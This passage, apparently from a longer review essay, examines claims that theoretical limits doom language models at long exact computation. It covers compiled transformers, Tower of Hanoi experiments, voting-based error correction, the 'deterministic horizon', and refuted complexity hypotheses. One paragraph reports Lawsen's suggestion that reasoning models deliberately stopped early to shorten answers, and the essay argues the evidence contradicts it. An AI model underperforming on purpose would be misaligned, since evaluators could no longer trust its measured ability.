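In March 2026, the company Percepta demonstrated such a machine running at full speed. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set to which programmers can compile C code. When the task is to add 3 and 5, the prompt contains instructions to put each number on a stack, add them and output the result. As the transformer executes these instructions, it writes 3, 5 and 8, along with tokens that record changes to the stack. No instruction takes more than five tokens.

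The network has seven layers and vectors of 36 entries, which gives about 64,000 weights, excluding its vocabulary tables. On an ordinary processor it writes more than 30,000 tokens per second, and it ran a Sudoku solver to completion on a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes.

It is this fast because its attention heads use keys with only two entries. To look up the value stored at index i, the network uses the query (i, 1) and gives index j the key (2j, −j²). The score is 2ij − j², which is highest when j = i, as in Pérez's proof. The keys are points on a curve in a plane, and the best key is the one furthest in the direction of the query. Because the points lie in order along the curve, a binary search can find it. To write a million tokens, ordinary attention takes about 500 billion comparisons per head, while a binary search with twenty comparisons per token would take 20 million.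 The method relies on hard attention, and Tzamos does not know whether exact softmax attention could be equally fast.

The post says that the model "learns an interpreter", but its next sentence refers to the "compilation machinery" that generated the weights. Percepta therefore built the interpreter, and the perfect Sudoku results show that the compiler works, not that a network discovered how to solve Sudoku. But if 64,000 weights can hold a general-purpose interpreter, lack of capacity would be a poor explanation for why a model with billions of weights fails to learn one.

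Tzamos suggests pairing the fast network with a slower, general one that decides what to compute. The general network would only have to write a correct program, which language models already do when they send code to an external interpreter. Tzamos argues that running the program inside the transformer is better because every intermediate step is visible in the text. But an ordinary interpreter can also print each step, with far less computation.

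## Published claims that expressivity results limit language models

Percepta showed that a transformer can run a Sudoku solver without a mistake if someone builds the right weights. Several widely read papers nevertheless argue that language models cannot carry out long exact computations. Their arguments are based on the number of operations in a forward pass, puzzles that models fail, and attempts to fix those failures with training.

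### Counting operations in *Hallucination Stations*

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a language model must fail at any task that takes more operations than the model performs. They assume that a model with vectors of d entries performs about N² × d operations on an input of N tokens, regardless of the task. On their system, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt.

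They combine this with the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, by which computers given enough extra time can solve problems they otherwise could not. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". The same would hold for agents, models that take actions on a user's behalf. One agent also could not check another's work, because checking would take at least as many operations as the task.

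A single pass does perform a fixed amount of computation, but N² × d is a poor estimate of it for short prompts. The 109 billion operations for 17 tokens come to 6.4 billion per token, or about two for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights, so attention contributes very little. The larger problem is that the theorem doesn't identify which tasks need more computation than a single pass performs. An algorithm that solves a task in n³ steps doesn't prove that the task requires n³ steps, because a faster algorithm may exist.

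Matrix multiplication is one of their examples. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices, but Volker Strassen found a faster one in the 1960s. The prompt has to contain both matrices, which takes at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, and the model's budget of N² × d operations grows faster than the number of multiplications. For n = 100, the textbook method takes a million multiplications, and the budget for this model is more than a trillion operations.

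Checking a product C = AB is easier still. One can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 tests is less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

Another example is listing all n^k strings of k tokens drawn from a set of n. Sikka and Sikka say that even asking how many strings there are runs into the same limit, but computing n^k takes only a few multiplications. Their last example is the travelling salesperson problem, where an agent has to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every other route means checking about 6 × 10^16 of them. A method from 1962, which finds the best routes through ever larger sets of cities, is exact and needs only about 420 million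 steps. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities, but this is true for any computer that uses the method.

### One pass, many passes and tool calls

The argument also treats the budget for one pass as the budget for a whole answer. Using the figures for DeepSeek-V3, and leaving out the cost of attention, the difference looks like this:

| What the model may do | Operations | Stages in sequence |
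|---|---|---|
| Write one token | 74 billion | 122 |
| Write 10,000 tokens | 740 trillion | 1.2 million |
| Run a program on a laptop core for a minute | 180 billion more | up to 180 billion more |

The tool call adds little computation but a great many sequential steps, which is what a pass lacks most.

Sikka and Sikka expect the limit to apply to reasoning models too, which write long chains of thought before they answer. They call this an intuition and plan to analyse it later. One of their two reasons is that every token still comes from the same basic operation, and a single step of the reasoning may need more computation than that operation provides. However, transformers can simulate a Turing machine one step per token, so any computation can be divided into small enough steps.

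Their other reason is that models can write far fewer tokens than many tasks need. This is often true, as with repeated password hashing, but it is a practical limit on time and context length that tools can ease. Their doubt about reasoning models has theoretical support only when the reasoning is very short. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) repeats the proof that reasoning of logarithmic length stays within TC0, and notes that the proof does not establish a sharp threshold for longer chains.

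Sikka and Sikka also concede that several language models working together can obviously do more than one, which undermines their claim about reasoning models. A model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 passes, each of which can use the results of the earlier ones. By operation count, this is the same as 10,000 copies of the model writing one token each. Their argument holds for a model that must answer in a single pass.

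A separate group of proofs uses computability theory to show that every language model must hallucinate. For any model, these proofs construct a question that it answers wrongly, and the same construction produces such a question for any ordinary computer program. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that such theorems need careful interpretation before anyone draws practical conclusions. A proof that some wrong answer exists doesn't determine how often wrong answers occur.

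### Tower of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment by Apple researchers as evidence about reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty the researchers could gradually increase. The best known is Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

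Moving n disks means moving the top n − 1 out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the n − 1 back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Most could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and soon fell to near zero. Close to that drop, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities, and suggested that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers. They inferred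 the lack of a general procedure directly from failure on large puzzles, without using any theorem about transformers.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, objected that the longest solutions don't fit into the models' output. Each move takes about ten tokens. The last column below adds a different calculation, the chance of a perfect solution for a model that gets each move wrong 1% of the time:

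| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million | practically 0 |

A full solution for 13 disks doesn't fit within 64,000 tokens, and the revised version of Apple's paper omits all puzzles with more than 12. But most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early on purpose, citing one model's explanation that it was stopping to keep its answer short. The revised paper gives good evidence against this. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, whereas a model that was only shortening its answer would have written correct moves until it stopped.

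Some of the other puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat with k seats only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With three seats, at most five pairs can cross, but the original experiment counted failures on six or more. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases. They point out that the models already failed with three pairs and two seats, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, so the mistake invalidates part of the data but not the main finding.

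Lawsen also asked models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than list the moves. In a small number of trials, the models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. They could therefore state the general rule, but they may have remembered the program, which is a standard textbook example. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure whether models can carry out the steps themselves.

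The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for much of the collapse. A model that follows the right rule but gets one move in a hundred wrong would usually solve the puzzle with five disks and almost never with ten. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random choice of tokens caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the likeliest token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random choice as the cause, but a model can also make mistakes by consistently giving a wrong move the highest probability. However, Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which counts against a constant error rate across puzzle sizes.

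### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. They called the model separately for every move, giving it the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which ordinary code passed to the next call.

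To correct errors, they asked for the same move several times until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, close to what they measured, accepting the first answer (k = 1) leaves practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three, which they used, raises it to 99.9%. Errors are not fully independent, so they also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

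The model had no solver to call, and the same weights applied one rule correctly in more than a million positions. This result contradicts the idea that language models can't reliably carry out a procedure they are given. It does not contradict Apple's measurements, because each call had a short context and outside code handled memory and voting. Meyerson and colleagues also chose in advance how to divide the task, so their experiment tests execution but not the ability to find a method.

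### *The Deterministic Horizon* and failed fine-tuning

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, make a more direct claim about architecture. Their main test gives a model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and asks for a series of swaps between neighbours that produces a target order. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They tested twelve models, which scored 17 to 42% with written reasoning alone on puzzles deeper than 20. With access to an exact solver, the same models scored 76 to 94%. Five of them did as follows:

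| Model | Reasoning alone | Told how many swaps | With solver | Depth where accuracy falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 78.3% | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 33.4% | 87.9% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 93.6% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 93.1% | 29 |

The solver finds the whole solution, so the model only has to pass on the problem and copy the answer. The gap is therefore the most a tool could contribute.

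Guo and colleagues call the depth in the last column the deterministic horizon, and for all twelve models it lies between 19 and 31. They propose that attention spreads more thinly as the reasoning gets longer, so later steps are more likely to go wrong. For GPT-4o, they fit the chance of m correct steps with roughly

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m²)

which falls to one half at 22 steps. A constant error rate of 2%, without the second term, would reach one half at 35. Any process that makes occasional mistakes and never corrects them has such a horizon, so its existence alone reveals little about transformers.

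Guo and colleagues offer a fine-tuning experiment as evidence that the limit comes from the architecture. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the best possible length, and its score rose by only 0.9 percentage points. They reasoned that if models failed merely because they preferred reasoning of the wrong length, training should have raised the score by at least 5 points, a threshold they set themselves.

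A failed training run can't show by itself that expressivity limits a model. Bai and colleagues' network failed to learn multiplication with one training method but learned it with another, although the architecture stayed the same. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training a transformer to write down every state enabled it to track state on longer inputs. Guo and colleagues say that larger models and datasets are needed to distinguish limited capacity from a lack of data.

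The theory does not predict a ceiling at this depth either. Their bound on what one attention layer can read allows about 2^18,425 different states for a large model, whereas 16 items have only 2^44 possible orders. They acknowledge that this limit is not reached here and that they have not derived the rising error rate from it. The puzzles can also be solved easily by going through the list repeatedly and swapping any neighbours in the wrong order. If a model writes out the list after each swap, each line differs from the previous one only in the order of two neighbouring items.

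The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that training can change the horizon. OpenAI's o3-mini had the longest horizon, 31, although it is smaller than o3, which had 29. The researchers attribute this to reasoning strategies that extend the horizon beyond what would be predicted from the architecture alone.

One of the researchers makes a much stronger claim in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), which presents a proof that the number of layers and the vector length alone set the ceiling, and that "no amount of training moves it". The conference paper estimates the horizon as 0.314 times the square root of the vector length, a formula fitted to four models, but reports that a formula based on the number of weights fits at least as well. Percepta's transformer has vectors of 36 entries, for which the square-root formula gives a horizon of about two steps, yet it ran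 a Sudoku solver to completion. That network uses hard attention, so it doesn't refute a theorem about softmax, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network's size determines how many exact steps it can take, whatever its weights.

### Limits that rested on refuted hypotheses

Many limits in complexity theory depend on an unproven assumption. A theorist shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for a famous hard problem, then assumes that the famous problem has none. A common choice has been 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions on three variables each.

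The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some δ > 0. Its strong form, SETH, stated that as the conditions involve more variables, no method does much better than trying all 2^n settings. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both in October 2026. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

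steps, and this exponent eventually grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The advantage appears only at absurd sizes. For one of OpenAI's algorithms, *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) calculates that the guaranteed running time beats trying every setting only when the number of variables and conditions has more than 300 million digits.

The refutation matters for transformers because SETH no longer supports several lower bounds on the number of steps needed to compute attention. In 2023, Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues used SETH to argue that computing attention over n tokens takes about n² steps. Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved the same year, also under SETH, that no algorithm with n^(2−ε) steps can approximate attention once the entries of the vectors are large enough. Gupta and colleagues added a related bound in 2026 for much shorter vectors.

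The bounds of Alman and Song and of Gupta and colleagues can instead rest on a weaker assumption about the Orthogonal Vectors problem. The problem is to decide whether two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s contain a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same position. The assumption is that no algorithm is much faster than checking all n² pairs. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, explains that a fast algorithm for this problem would have refuted SETH, but that the new algorithms are not known to give one, so the assumption remains open.

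Attention can be computed in fewer than n² steps when the vectors have a fixed length. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, give an algorithm that takes about n^(2 − 2/(k+1)) steps, where k is half the vector length, rounded down. With two or three entries per vector, the number of steps is nearly proportional to n. Many models use 128 entries per head, which makes the exponent 1.97 and reduces the number of steps by about a third at a million tokens, before counting the logarithmic factors that the formula leaves out.

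The two-entry case is relevant to Percepta's fast network, whose designer did not know whether exact softmax could match the speed of hard attention. Huang and Chen show that it nearly can if all the keys are available in advance. Their data structure does not cover text generation, which adds a new key with every token.

These results all concern how fast a computer can calculate attention, not what a model can do with it. Outside AI, *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) looks for a new assumption to replace SETH in justifying limits on how fast two texts can be compared. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists other hardness hypotheses that were refuted within weeks, each by an algebraic algorithm. However, Brunner and colleagues show that many limits based on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms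 do not contradict.

The main limits on transformers depend on the following assumptions:

| Limit | Unproved assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision stays within TC0 | None | Proved |
| With bounded attention scores, changing one token has a vanishing effect on the output as the input grows | None | Proved |
| One layer is not enough for parity | None | Proved |
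| A fixed-depth transformer cannot track five cups at every length | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open |
| Attention with large entries and growing vectors takes about n² steps | Formerly SETH, now Orthogonal Vectors | SETH refuted, Orthogonal Vectors open |
| A transformer that writes polynomially many steps cannot solve 3-SAT in general | P ≠ NP | Open |

The proved limits are secure, but none of them gives an input length at which an existing language model must fail.

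Stronger unconditional results exist for weaker machines. Chukhin proves that constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates can hardly improve on exhaustive search for Orthogonal Vectors when the vectors are somewhat longer than in the usual conjecture. Such circuits also need exponentially many gates to compute parity. But these bounds do not apply to transformers, because the circuits lack the majority gates that can simulate attention.

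### What mathematics by AI shows

In the 1980s, the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that no computer program could match human mathematical understanding. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) recalls this argument and Douglas Hofstadter's idea that intelligence depends on self-reference. Aaronson notes that the AI systems of 2026 outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, although nobody built self-reference into them.

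The mathematical results of the following months are the strongest evidence of this kind. The blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, late November 2026) describes AI-made proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP. Another proof established that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, not the n³ in *Hallucination Stations*.

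Many of these proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A long proof in Lean has far more than 31 steps that depend on each other. AI systems can therefore produce long, exact chains of reasoning, and one such chain is enough to refute the general claim that they "unavoidably" fail at complex tasks. The proofs also show that a system can get past a horizon when a checker rejects wrong steps, because this keeps errors from accumulating, as voting did in Tower of Hanoi.

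The papers in the *OpenAI Math Collection* reveal much less about transformers. The collection attributes them to an unreleased internal model whose architecture OpenAI has not published. It may be an ordinary transformer, or it may contain loops or recurrent layers. The models also reason at length in writing before they produce a proof, so their success does not conflict with any theorem about a single forward pass. Their success also does not show that a model can search or learn new concepts within a single pass.

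Published successes are also a poor guide to reliability. A system can fail many times for every proof that Lean accepts, and a list of accepted proofs leaves out the failures. OpenAI warns that some results without a Lean version may have problems. A model that can prove a famous conjecture with a checker may still make mistakes in a long calculation that nobody checks.

AI may eventually find some of the missing proofs about computation. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Lance Fortnow disagrees in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) and does not expect to live to see one "by man or machine". He points out that such a proof would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on certain problems, and that we have no real idea why neural networks are as powerful as they are.
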